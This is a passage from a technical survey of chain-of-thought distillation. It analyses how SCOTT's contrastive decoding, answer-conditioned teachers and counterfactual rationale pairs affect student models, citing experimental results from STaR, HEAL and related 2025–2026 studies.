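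where *γ* is the strength of the guidance. At *γ* = 1 this is ordinary decoding. At *γ* = 2 it becomes 2 log *P*(*t* | *c*) − log *P*(*t*), which is the *SCOTT* rule with the gold answer as the condition. Sanchez and colleagues usually removed the whole prompt for the unconditional term, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the question and the worked examples and removed only the answer. The wrong-answer version corresponds to what Sanchez and colleagues call negative prompting, in which the second pass has a prompt that the output should move away from.

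Their experiments suggest that a strength of 2 is high for some purposes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, a model with 2 billion parameters solved 19.5% of tasks on the first attempt without guidance, 20.9% at a strength of 1.5 and 16.5% at 2. On school mathematics problems, weak guidance made chains of thought more accurate, but strong guidance made them less accurate. In a chatbot experiment, however, people judging how well replies followed an instruction liked a strength of 3 best and preferred it to no guidance 75% of the time. The best strength seems to depend on whether the aim is a correct answer or close adherence to a condition. Adherence matters for *SCOTT* because the answer is already known, but its rationales should also be correct.

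### Nonsense tokens and the cutoff

In one example from Li and colleagues' own work, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. The token made no sense in the sentence, but the contrast between the two models was larger for it than for any other token, including sensible continuations such as "1961".

Their solution was a plausibility cutoff. Before comparing the models, they discarded every token whose probability under the large model was less than a fraction *α* of the most probable token's:

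$$\text{keep } t \text{ only if } \; P_{\text{large}}(t) \ge \alpha \max_w P_{\text{large}}(w), \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

In the worked step above, the most probable token under the gold answer has a probability of 0.40, so the cutoff would be 0.04. This would remove the nonsense token and keep A and B, and B would score highest. The cutoff also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability close to 1, so the contrast between them was close to zero and many bad continuations scored higher. With the cutoff, "orn" can be the only token left.

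The equations and code for *SCOTT* have no such cutoff, but its rule is less likely to pick nonsense tokens than a pure difference, because it counts the probability under the gold answer twice. A token with a probability of 0.001 under the gold answer must be more than 1,250 times less likely under the other answer to beat token B. With the probabilities that Li and colleagues reported, "NetMessage" would have a ratio of about 0.0001. Their large model gave "1961" a probability of 0.1, so its ratio would be at least 0.01, and it would easily beat "NetMessage".

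When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the score for how closely generated text resembles human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text quality held up much better in *SCOTT*, where annotators judged 97% of the contrastive rationales grammatical. A cutoff would still be a sensible precaution, and it would add little computation because it uses probabilities that the teacher has already computed. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds the same cutoff to classifier-free guidance, because a model should avoid a token it finds very unlikely under the normal prompt, even if the token points strongly to that prompt. The combined method no longer has a clean probabilistic interpretation, but it worked well in practice.

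### What annotators made of the rationales

Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 100 StrategyQA rationales for grammar, for information not already in the question, and for whether they justified the answer. The shares that passed were:

| How the teacher chose tokens | Grammatical | New information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with an empty answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
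| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Contrast with a wrong answer raised the share of rationales that supported the answer by 15 percentage points and the share with new information by 17, but lowered the grammar score by 2 points. It did slightly better than contrast with an empty answer, but a gap of 5 points is within sampling error for a study of this size. Even with the best method, 37% of the teacher's rationales did not support the answer it was given.

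The annotators often disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide differences between methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact shares. The disagreement also shows that whether a rationale supports an answer is partly a matter of opinion.

One example in the paper is the question of whether the writer Sam Harris worships Shiva, with the gold answer no. Greedy decoding produces the rationale that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, and therefore Harris does not worship Shiva. The first premise is false, and together the premises suggest the opposite answer. Both contrastive versions instead describe Harris as an atheist. We would expect this from the rule, because "Hindu" should be more likely when the answer is yes, and "atheist" when it is no.

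Contrast did not always produce a sound argument. For another question, whether a dozen pickles are good for easing hypertension, the gold answer is also no. The greedy rationale is about calories. Contrast with the wrong answer produced a rationale about sodium, which is more relevant because salt raises blood pressure. It gives a recommended daily intake of 2,400 milligrams and puts the sodium in a dozen pickles at about 0.5 grams. That is only about a fifth of the recommended intake, so the numbers make the pickles look harmless. The 0.5-gram figure is also false, since a single large pickle can contain that much. Yet the annotators rated this rationale above the greedy one. The contrast helped the teacher find the right subject, but the rule does not check whether a premise is true or whether the conclusion follows from it.

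Wang and colleagues also used LAS to measure how much the rationales helped a second model predict the gold answer. On all four datasets, both contrastive versions scored higher than greedy decoding and human-written rationales, and contrasting with a wrong answer scored highest. However, a rationale can also help the second model simply by containing the answer.

### Why the rule favours words that state the answer

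In a rationale for the CommonsenseQA question about the cup and the river, the teacher might have written "A cup held upright fills under a". The next word could be "steady", as in a steady stream, or "waterfall", which is the gold answer. With invented probabilities, "steady" might have 0.30 when the teacher is given the gold answer and 0.25 when it is given a wrong one, for a score of −1.02. "Waterfall" might have 0.20 and 0.01, for a score of 1.39. Greedy decoding would choose "steady", but contrastive decoding would choose "waterfall", because the probability of the answer word depends most on which answer the teacher is given.

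Bayes' rule shows that this is a general tendency. If the pass with an empty answer gave each token its average probability over all possible answers, the plausibility growth would equal

$$G(t \mid a^*) = \log P(a^* \mid q, t_{<i}, t) - \log P(a^* \mid q, t_{<i})$$

*G* would measure how much the new token raises the probability of the gold answer for someone reading the rationale. A good reason raises this probability, but a plain statement of the answer usually raises it more. With a wrong answer in the second pass, *G* measures how much the token shifts the odds between the gold answer and that wrong one.

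The identity is only approximate because using a prompt with a gap in it is not the same as averaging over answers. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar identity for tokens that lead to success or failure. They warn that it holds only if the two contexts correspond to actual success and failure. Free-text contexts may also differ in format, length or the values they reveal, and these differences affect the ratio.

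Sanchez and colleagues ranked tokens by the same kind of difference for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". At many steps, "dragon" and "dragons" ranked near the top, while unrelated dates and places ranked near the bottom. The top-ranked words often came from the prompt. In *SCOTT*, the two prompts differ only in the answer, so the words most likely to rank high are those that repeat the answer.

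The effect can be much larger on the answer than on the reasoning. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra information about a mathematics problem and measured how much this changed its predictions for each token of a solution. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average of log-ratios like *G*. Giving the model only the final answer changed its predictions of the reasoning very little. The divergence was 0.022 per reasoning token and 0.527 per answer token, about 24 times as much. With a complete correct solution, the figures were 0.075 and 0.253.

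Training on these predictions also worked less well when the extra information was only the answer. Students with 4 billion parameters averaged 19.0% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 27.5% when the extra information was a correct solution and 16.7% before training. But competition problems need long derivations, and knowing the answer to a commonsense question may help more in choosing which facts to mention. In the Shiva example, the answer alone made "atheist", a step in the argument, more likely.

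The results of Nguyen and colleagues also differ by subject. They tested whether log-ratios of this kind are higher for correct solutions than for incorrect ones. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they contrasted a helpful explanation with an incorrect one. The correct solution had the higher average score only 50.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. All five ways of using the score in training gave an accuracy between 24% and 34%, compared with 64% for training on the correctness of final answers alone. On biology questions, where another model was given the gold answer, the correct solution had the higher score 81% to 92% of the time, and training with the score raised accuracy. The *SCOTT* datasets, which test knowledge more than calculation, are probably closer to the biology questions. But part of the biology result may come from the final answers, since a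 model given the gold answer will assign it a high probability when it appears in a solution.

A rationale should reach a conclusion, so it can state the answer. But if it states the answer instead of giving a reason, the student can learn to copy the answer from the text. The human evaluation in *SCOTT* suggests that contrastive decoding did more than add such statements, since the share of rationales with new information also rose. However, annotators did not judge whether a rationale seemed supportive because of the new information or because it stated the answer.

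### Costs and access

Contrastive decoding needs two model passes for every token, where greedy decoding needs one. In the original method of Li and colleagues, the second pass takes little computation because it uses a very small model, but in *SCOTT* both passes use the full 20-billion-parameter teacher. The training set also contains a rationale for a wrong answer to each question, so the teacher does about four times as much computation as it would to write greedy rationales for the gold answers only. This computation is done only once, to build the training set, because the student answers questions without the teacher.

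The same computation could instead be used to run a larger teacher. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided models twice their size on nine benchmarks. They found no significant difference on five, while the guided models did better on two and the larger models did better on the other two. These benchmarks measured accuracy, not the quality of explanations, so contrastive decoding may still be the better use of computation for writing rationales. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with greedy decoding from a larger teacher.

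Access to the teacher's probabilities may be a greater obstacle than computation. The method needs the probability of every candidate token under both prompts, and Kajitsuka and colleagues note that proprietary models often do not provide these, so most work on distilling chains of thought uses only the text that a teacher writes. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using GPT-NeoX, whose probabilities they needed only to write the rationales. The student then trained on ordinary text, so it did not have to share the teacher's tokenizer, as it would if it trained directly on the teacher's probabilities.

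A researcher with access only to a teacher's text can sample several rationales and discard the bad ones. *HEAL* uses a quality check to build its training set this way. Filtering can remove a rationale that is unrelated to the answer, but it can't make the teacher write a better one.

### Contrast in more recent training data

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) later tested contrastive decoding as a way to produce training text in general, using models of about 100 million parameters. The researchers generated text by contrasting a good model with a weaker one, using the cutoff of Li and colleagues, and trained new models on a mixture of 30% generated and 70% original text. This improved average performance on seven tasks by 4.9% compared with training on the original text alone. Text from ordinary sampling improved it by 3.0%, and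 text from ordinary sampling with the cutoff improved it by 0.7%, so the gain came from the contrast and not from removing unlikely tokens.

The improvement was largest where models had to keep track of facts. On a test of following objects as their states change, accuracy was 30.4% with contrastive text and 28.1% with ordinary samples. On a test of English grammar, ordinary samples were slightly better. The headline result used an early version of the good model as the weak model, which worked best of the several kinds tried. With the other kinds, the average improvement was at most 3.6%, no better than ordinary sampling restricted to the 200 most probable tokens. The choice of weak model therefore seems to matter as much as the decision to use contrast. The study used stories, encyclopedia articles and similar text, so it offers only indirect support for contrastive rationales.

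*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) guides decoding in another way to turn mathematicians' solutions into training data. Experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in, and models learn poorly from solutions with these gaps. The student therefore writes a fuller solution, proposing one token at a time. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that can see the expert's solution. If the teacher gives the proposed token a high enough probability, the token stays; otherwise the teacher supplies its own. For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, training on these solutions worked better than training on solutions the teacher wrote alone, which often mentioned the expert's text. For an older model that did not produce long chains of thought, training on these solutions worked slightly worse than training on the teacher's.

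Mendes and colleagues save the contrast for training. They use a second frozen copy that sees only a list of the expert's intermediate results, without the reasoning between them. The loss for each solution is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big[D(P_S \,\|\, P_T) - \gamma\, D(P_S \,\|\, P_N)\big]$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at each token, *P*<sub>S</sub> is the student's distribution, *P*<sub>T</sub> is that of the copy with the full solution, and *P*<sub>N</sub> is that of the copy with only the results. The weight *γ* is between 0 and 1. Training moves the student towards predictions based on the full reasoning and away from those based on results alone, which tend to jump to a known value without deriving it. This contrastive loss gave better results than ordinary imitation in every setting they compared.

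The copy with only the results is much like the *SCOTT* teacher, which is given the answer but no reasoning to follow. *SCOTT* favours the tokens that the answer makes more likely, while Mendes and colleagues penalise them. Both choices can make sense, because the answer to a commonsense question often indicates which fact is relevant, as it did for Sam Harris. In a long mathematical derivation, however, having the answer lets a model write the right result without deriving it.

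## What showing the teacher the answer does to the training data

A teacher that sees the answer can write rationales it would be very unlikely to write otherwise. Suppose the question is 47 × 86. A teacher that sees only the question has to multiply before it can state the result, barring a very lucky guess. A teacher that also sees the answer can always open with "The answer is 4,042" and then add arithmetic that ends at that number. The student doesn't see the answer, so if it learns to imitate this teacher, it will state a number before doing the arithmetic needed to find it.

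In symbols, an answer-blind teacher samples its rationale from *P*(*r* | *q*), while a teacher that sees the gold answer samples from *P*(*r* | *q*, *a*\*). Answer-blind sampling usually comes with a filter, as in the work of Ho and colleagues, which keeps only rationales that end in the gold answer. The rationales that pass have the distribution

$$P(r \mid q, \text{kept}) = P(r \mid q)\,\frac{P(a^* \mid q, r)}{P(a^* \mid q)}$$

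By Bayes' rule the right-hand side equals *P*(*r* | *q*, *a*\*), so filtering and showing the answer are equivalent in theory, but they differ in practice because a language model given the answer in its prompt does not carry out this calculation. It continues the text the way similar texts usually continue, often by justifying the stated answer. Filtering can only select from rationales that the teacher would write without seeing the answer.

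Wang and colleagues give an example of such a justification. The question is whether workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks, and the gold answer is yes. With greedy decoding, GPT-NeoX wrote that they do, that people use chopsticks in China, and that the workers therefore eat with chopsticks. This rationale states its conclusion first and supports it only with a fact about China, although Nissan's headquarters is in Japan.

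### STaR and the hint

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed a model the answers to questions it had got wrong so that it could learn from them. The model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, acted as its own teacher. It wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and rationales that led to the right answer went into the training set. When its answer was wrong, it tried again with the correct choice marked in the prompt, a step the paper calls rationalization. If the new rationale ended in the marked answer, the researchers added it to the training set with the mark removed from the prompt, as though the model had needed no hint. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on this set and repeated the cycle with the fine-tuned model.

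Without the hints, the model would have learned nothing from questions it kept failing. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, although hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it. Hints had little chance to help there because they added only 0.5% of the training questions.

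Zelikman and colleagues also reported a failure they call hint short-cutting. In some runs, they left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not forget how to use them. The model learned that the final answer always matches the hint. One question was where Billy might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then answered "train station", the hinted choice. *SCOTT* was later meant to fix this kind of disagreement between rationale and answer.

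*SCOTT* relies on the hint much more heavily. It gives the teacher an answer for every rationale, whereas GPT-J received the answer only after it had failed.

### The same problems with the answer shown and hidden

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured what this costs. Their teacher and student were both Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. It worked through a set of mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers discarded every chain with a wrong final answer and kept the 935 problems that had a correct chain under both prompts. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of chains, with identical settings and without the answer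 in either copy's input. The accuracies, in per cent and averaged over three runs, were:

| Benchmark | Answer hidden from teacher | Answer shown to teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on chains written with the answer hidden therefore left its accuracy unchanged, while training on chains written with the answer shown made it lose ability it already had. The loss grew with difficulty. On the easiest of the five levels, both students scored 95.3%, but on the fourth level the hidden-answer student scored 95.6% and the shown-answer student 74.2%. Filtering for correct answers cannot catch the problem, because every chain in both sets ends with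 the correct answer.

The chains written with the answer in view were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test whether length explained the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each chain written without the answer to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained a student on the result. That student scored 95.0%, so length was not the cause.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar loss with another model when they showed it a full correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses written without the solution barely changed its score on MATH-500, from 92.2% to 90.9%. Training on responses written with the solution lowered that score to 65.5%, and lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8%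 to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of words such as "wait" and "maybe", which express uncertainty about the reasoning. In a separate set of generations, responses contained about 180 such words on average without the solution and 9 with it. However, the training responses written with the solution were also about a sixth as long as those written without it, and the experiment did not control for length.

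### Early answers and the instruction to justify

Lee and colleagues call a chain answer-first if the gold answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. When the teacher was shown the answer, 47.4% of the training chains were answer-first, compared with 26.6% when it was hidden. Some chains in the hidden condition may be answer-first because a short answer such as "2" can turn up early by chance.

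The students picked up the habit of stating the final answer early. On new problems, the student trained on answer-shown chains did so 48.7% of the time, and the other student 36.5%. The rates were still 45.2% and 35.8% on problems that both students and the original model solved, so wrong guesses don't fully explain the gap. The student trained on answer-shown chains also wrote longer chains at test time than the other student, although its training chains had been shorter. It produced no answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens in 7.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It had apparently learned to work toward an answer given in advance, and had trouble finishing without one.

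The researchers then split the 935 answer-shown chains into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. In the main run, the student trained on the early-answer group scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the student trained on the other group scored 86.2%. Because the two groups contain different problems, the researchers also trained control students on answer-blind chains for each set of problems, and these scored 94.0% and 94.8%. Over three runs, the early-answer group did 16.9 points worse than the other group after subtracting the difference between the controls.

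Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by deleting the line that first stated the answer from each early chain. This line was about 1.4% of the chain's text, and removing it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. Chains that stated the answer late still lowered their student's accuracy by 8.6 points.

In a further experiment, the teacher always saw the answer and only the instruction changed:

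| Prompt to the teacher | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with a request to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, "final-check" instruction | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3 |

The last two instructions do not ask the teacher to argue for the answer. Under them, seeing the answer lowered the score by about one point, while the request to reason towards it accounted for the other fifteen. The *SCOTT* prompt does not explicitly make this request, but it is implicit in the worked examples, each of which follows an answer with a human justification.

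Across eight reasoning models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, and it was larger for models whose answer-first rate rose more when they were shown the answer (a correlation of 0.96). The loss also occurs when one model is trained on another's chains. A Qwen3-8B student lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when trained on answer-shown chains from two unrelated teachers. In programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution and every training chain passed its tests, the pass rate fell from 68.3% to 58.8%.

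### Multiple-choice questions and derivations

The loss did not appear on multiple-choice questions about knowledge and science, which are the closest of these tests to the *SCOTT* datasets. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the answer-blind student scored 54.8% and the answer-shown student 54.0%. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student 40.2%, a difference of about five questions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm is limited to tasks where a model must derive the answer.

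Their result is weaker evidence about *SCOTT* than it first appears, because it comes from the same two students, which were trained on mathematics chains. The experiment tested whether a bad habit learned in mathematics carries over to multiple-choice questions, not what happens when a student trains on answer-conditioned rationales for those questions. *STaR* comes closer to testing the second, and its hinted rationales for CommonsenseQA went with a gain of 3.7 points. But those rationales also added questions that were missing from the other training set, which may explain the gain.

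Related experiments from 2026 use on-policy self-distillation. The student writes a chain, and a copy of the same model, shown extra information, predicts each next token. These predictions are the student's training targets. Kim and colleagues contrast chemistry, where the method quickly raised scores, with mathematics, where it lowered them. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a copy shown the gold answer hardly changed a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on science questions (29.3% before and 30.3% after), because the copy's predictions were almost the same as the student's own. They warn that such a teacher justifies an answer instead of deriving it, and cite *SCOTT* for having identified the problem. However, the reasoning shortcut in *SCOTT* is a fault in the student, not the teacher, and Wang and colleagues addressed it with a teacher that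 always sees an answer.

Other work on this method suggests that the extra information may not be the source of the gains. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found that teachers shown only the problem often did as well as teachers shown a worked solution, or better. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), ranks the bare final answer, which is what the *SCOTT* teacher is shown, as the riskiest thing to show a teacher, because it presupposes the result without supplying any reasoning.

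These results suggest that counterfactual rationale distillation could harm a student on mathematics or code, but this is untested. Wang and colleagues used no dataset that needs long derivations, and Lee and colleagues used neither contrastive decoding nor rationales for wrong answers. Contrastive decoding might increase the harm, since it favours words that state the answer, and stating the answer early caused most of the harm in mathematics. The Nissan example suggests otherwise, because contrast with a wrong answer produced a rationale that stated its conclusion last, after saying that the headquarters is in Japan and that people there eat with chopsticks.

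Rationales that state the answer early would also complicate any test of whether the student's answer depends on its rationale, since a student that copies its answer from the first line depends only on that line.

### Sampling without the answer

The simplest remedy is to hide the answer from the teacher and keep only the chains that reach it. This worked well for Lee and colleagues, whose teacher could solve most of the problems, but it loses the questions a teacher cannot solve. *HEAL* sampled 64 chains per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, and for about 13% of the hard problems none was correct. When Lee and colleagues added hinted chains for the failures, as in *STaR*, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 91.2%, from 95.2% with the answer-blind chains alone.

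On multiple-choice questions, the filter also passes bad rationales that reach the right answer by luck, as Ho and colleagues warned. There could be many of these. GPT-NeoX scored 38% on CommonsenseQA. If it knew the answer to 22.5% of the questions and guessed among five choices on the rest, it would get that score, and about 41% of the rationales passing the filter would come from lucky guesses. The problem is worse with yes/no questions, which Zelikman and colleagues list as a limitation of *STaR* for this reason. They also found that sampling more varied rationales made the problem worse, because more of them reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

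A teacher that needs the answer can be told to derive the result first, which recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 points in the experiment above. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for correcting a student's faulty draft. The prompt describes the supplied answer as "a checking hint, not evidence", requires every step to rest on supplied documents, and forbids any mention of the hint. The *SCOTT* datasets don't include such documents, so a teacher would have to supply the facts from memory and might invent some to fit the answer.

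### Repairing a failed attempt

*HEAL* limits how much of the chain the teacher writes after seeing the answer. The teacher first attempts the problem unaided. If it fails, the method measures the teacher's uncertainty at each step as the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is high when many tokens seem possible. The method finds the largest jump in entropy within the first third of the chain and keeps the chain up to the step before it. The teacher then continues with the answer as a hint.

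A filter then looks for steps that jump to the answer. For each step *s*<sub>t</sub> it computes

$$R_t = \frac{\text{perplexity of } s_t}{-\log P(a^* \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

Perplexity measures how surprising the step is, and the denominator is small when the answer has become nearly certain. A step with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the answer at a loss of 2 has a ratio of about 1. A step with a perplexity of 8 that leaves the loss at only 0.1 has a ratio of about 73. The filter ignores the last two steps, where a chain should state its conclusion, scores each chain by the highest ratio among its other steps, and discards the 20% of chains with the highest scores. Contrastive decoding tends to favour the jumps to the answer that this filter penalises.

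The main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter student in three stages, first on unaided chains, then on chains written with a hint from the start, and finally on repaired chains. The student reached 54.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.2% for answer-blind sampling with the same number of attempts. Without the filter it reached 42.1%, and without the repairs 42.3%. GPT-5.4 judged 8 of 30 repaired chains invalid or reliant on the answer before filtering, and 3 of 30 after. However, the filter is crude, since 13 of 30 chains it had rejected were acceptable.

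Hinted chains seem to have helped in *HEAL* even without the filter, but they did harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The students' starting points may explain the difference. Qwen3-8B was learning from its own chains and could already solve nearly all of MATH-500, so it had little to gain. The *HEAL* student was much weaker than its teacher and gained examples for problems that answer-blind sampling had left out. A repaired chain also starts with reasoning that the teacher wrote before seeing the answer, which may delay the first statement of the result.

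### Choosing rationales by their effect on the student

Another approach samples several answer-blind rationales and keeps those that help the student most. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, call their version MoRSD and score each rationale by its "rationale difficulty":

$$\text{RD}(r, q) = \frac{\text{PPL}(a^* \mid r, q)}{\text{PPL}(a^* \mid q)}$$

PPL is the student's perplexity on the gold answer, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability the student gives it. If that probability is 0.25 from the question alone and 0.5 with the rationale, the perplexity falls from 4 to 2 and the score is 0.5. The method first limits the share of rationales that ended in a wrong answer, then removes near-duplicates until six remain per question, and keeps the three with the lowest scores.

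On StrategyQA, a student with 250 million parameters reached 65.7% accuracy after this selection and 60.8% after ordinary distillation. The scoring step may not explain the gain, because removing it made no difference on StrategyQA in a test with a 60-million-parameter student. Removing it did lower that student's accuracy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 11.3% to 7.3%. Like contrastive decoding, the scoring also favours rationales that state the answer.

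When the teacher answers wrongly, Yan and colleagues still keep some of its rationales if they make the gold answer more likely for the student. They then train the student to follow these rationales with the gold answer. This raised accuracy on StrategyQA slightly, from 64.9% to 65.7%. The same practice could be counterproductive for *SCOTT*, because if a rationale argues for the wrong answer, the student learns to write one conclusion and give another.

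### Rationales for wrong answers

None of these remedies directly supplies the counterfactual half of the *SCOTT* training data. Filtering can keep the rationales in which a teacher that hasn't seen the gold answer reaches it, but a counterfactual rationale has to support a chosen wrong answer, which a competent teacher will seldom reach on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore show the teacher the wrong answer as if it were correct.

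The teacher's own wrong attempts could be used for counterfactual pairs instead. Filtering normally discards these attempts, but each contains a rationale written without seeing the answer and the wrong answer it led to. GPT-NeoX would produce many of them, and on a yes/no question any wrong attempt ends in the answer that a counterfactual pair needs. Some would contain a slip that leaves the answer unsupported, so they would need checking. Rationale difficulty could be used for this check, with the wrong answer in place of the gold one.

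The main drawback of a teacher's own mistakes is that they occur mostly on questions that are hard for it. Counterfactual pairs matter most on easy questions, because a student can answer those without using its rationale.

Wrong attempts can also do harm if a student learns to write them. When Yan and colleagues trained on the teacher's own answers, right or wrong, instead of the gold ones, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 65.7% to 61.7%. *SCOTT* avoids this by computing the counterfactual loss on the answer alone, so the student reads the misleading rationale but does not learn to produce it. This probably also makes showing the teacher a wrong answer less risky than showing it the gold one, because the habit that Lee and colleagues measured comes from learning to write answer-conditioned rationales. A training set could therefore combine answer-blind rationales for gold answers with answer-conditioned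 rationales for wrong ones, though none of these studies tried this.

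## How the student is trained: rationales for wrong answers

To discourage the reasoning shortcut, Wang and colleagues add counterfactual pairs to the student's training. In these pairs, the rationale argues for a wrong answer and the student has to give that answer.

### Building a counterfactual pair

The wrong answer, *a*′, follows the same rule as in contrastive decoding: it is the opposite answer if there are two choices, and a random wrong one if there are more. The teacher then writes a rationale *r*′ for *a*′ as if it were correct, again using contrastive decoding but with the roles of the two answers swapped. In the released code, the second pass is given the gold answer, so the rule favours tokens that are likelier under the wrong answer than under the right one. Each question gets one wrong answer and one rationale for it, and neither changes during the student's training.

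The student, T5, has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the output token by token. In ordinary training, the decoder predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing, though the name has nothing to do with the teacher model. Wang and colleagues use it to place *r*′ in the decoder, where the student's own rationale would normally be. The decoder computes the answer the same way whether or not the student wrote the preceding text, so a student that learns to follow *r*′ has a good chance of also following the rationales it writes itself.

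The loss for this pair covers only the tokens of the wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The student therefore does not practice writing arguments for false conclusions. The code also excludes the words "So the answer is", which link the rationale to the answer.

The factual loss is the standard one, over the rationale and the gold answer, and the total is the sum of the two. Split up as before, it has three terms:

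$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(r \mid q) \;-\; \log P(a^* \mid q, r) \;-\; \log P(a' \mid q, r')$$

The first term trains the student to write rationales. The other two train it to answer the same question, but with different rationales and different answers.

Finally, each example has the keyword [Factual] or [Counterfactual] at the start of both the encoder's input and the decoder's output. According to the paper, this avoids confusing the student about its task. Amazon Science says more specifically that it keeps training on false rationales from harming the student's performance. At test time the code puts the factual tag in both places, so the student answers every test question in factual mode.

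### The strawberry question in both modes

The question about back pain and strawberries, whose gold answer is no, would produce these two training examples:

| | Factual pass | Counterfactual pass |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder input | [Factual] Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries? | [Counterfactual] Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries? |
| Start of decoder text | [Factual] | [Counterfactual] |
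| Rationale | The body needs the spine for support, so someone with back pain could not pick strawberries. | Many farms grow strawberries on raised tables, so someone with back pain can pick them without bending. |
| Answer | no | yes |
| What the loss covers | the whole output | "yes" |

The factual rationale paraphrases the one in the paper. The paper prints no rationale for "yes", so the one above is invented.

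Suppose that the student starts out ignoring its rationales and gives "no" a probability of 0.9 in both passes. Its answer loss is then 0.11 in the factual pass and 2.30 in the counterfactual pass, where the target is "yes". Training will mainly reduce the counterfactual loss, which the student can lower in two ways. It can let the rationale about raised tables make "yes" more likely, which is what Wang and colleagues want. Or it can learn to give the opposite of its usual answer whenever it sees the counterfactual tag, in which case the rationale has no effect.

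Wang and colleagues print only one complete pair of rationales, for the question of whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The factual rationale begins with the claim that the wildcat is not a predator of the jackrabbit, and the counterfactual rationale begins with the claim that it is. A student could answer correctly in both cases by checking for the word "not", and its answers would then depend on only that word of the rationale.

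### How the code weighs the two losses

The equations weight the two losses equally, as does the released StrategyQA script, which multiplies each by 0.5. However, the code averages each loss over the tokens it covers instead of summing over them, which changes the balance considerably.

The factual output for the strawberry question is about 40 tokens long, so the gold answer "no" contributes about one fortieth of the factual loss. The counterfactual loss covers only "yes" and an end-of-text token, so "yes" contributes half. The wrong answer therefore counts about 20 times as much in the counterfactual loss as the gold answer does in the factual loss. As a result, this script trains the student to answer correctly in counterfactual mode much more strongly than the equations imply.

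Each training step takes 16 factual and 16 counterfactual examples. The code shuffles the two sets independently, so both versions of a question seldom appear in the same step. The script runs through the factual training set at most ten times, stopping earlier if the factual loss on held-out questions no longer improves. It keeps the version of the student with the lowest held-out factual loss. The counterfactual loss does not affect this choice, so the script may discard a version that follows counterfactual rationales much better.

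### What the loss requires of the student

Wang and colleagues say the counterfactual pairs remove the shortcut, since the student must now give different answers to the same question. The loss supports a weaker conclusion. The argument below is based on the formulas, not on experiments.

The table gives the lowest answer loss the student can reach under different strategies, assuming that it is certain of the gold answer to every training question and that every rationale makes its conclusion clear. The values in the factual column hold for any number of answer choices.

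| Strategy | Factual pair | Counterfactual pair, two choices | Five choices | Eight choices |
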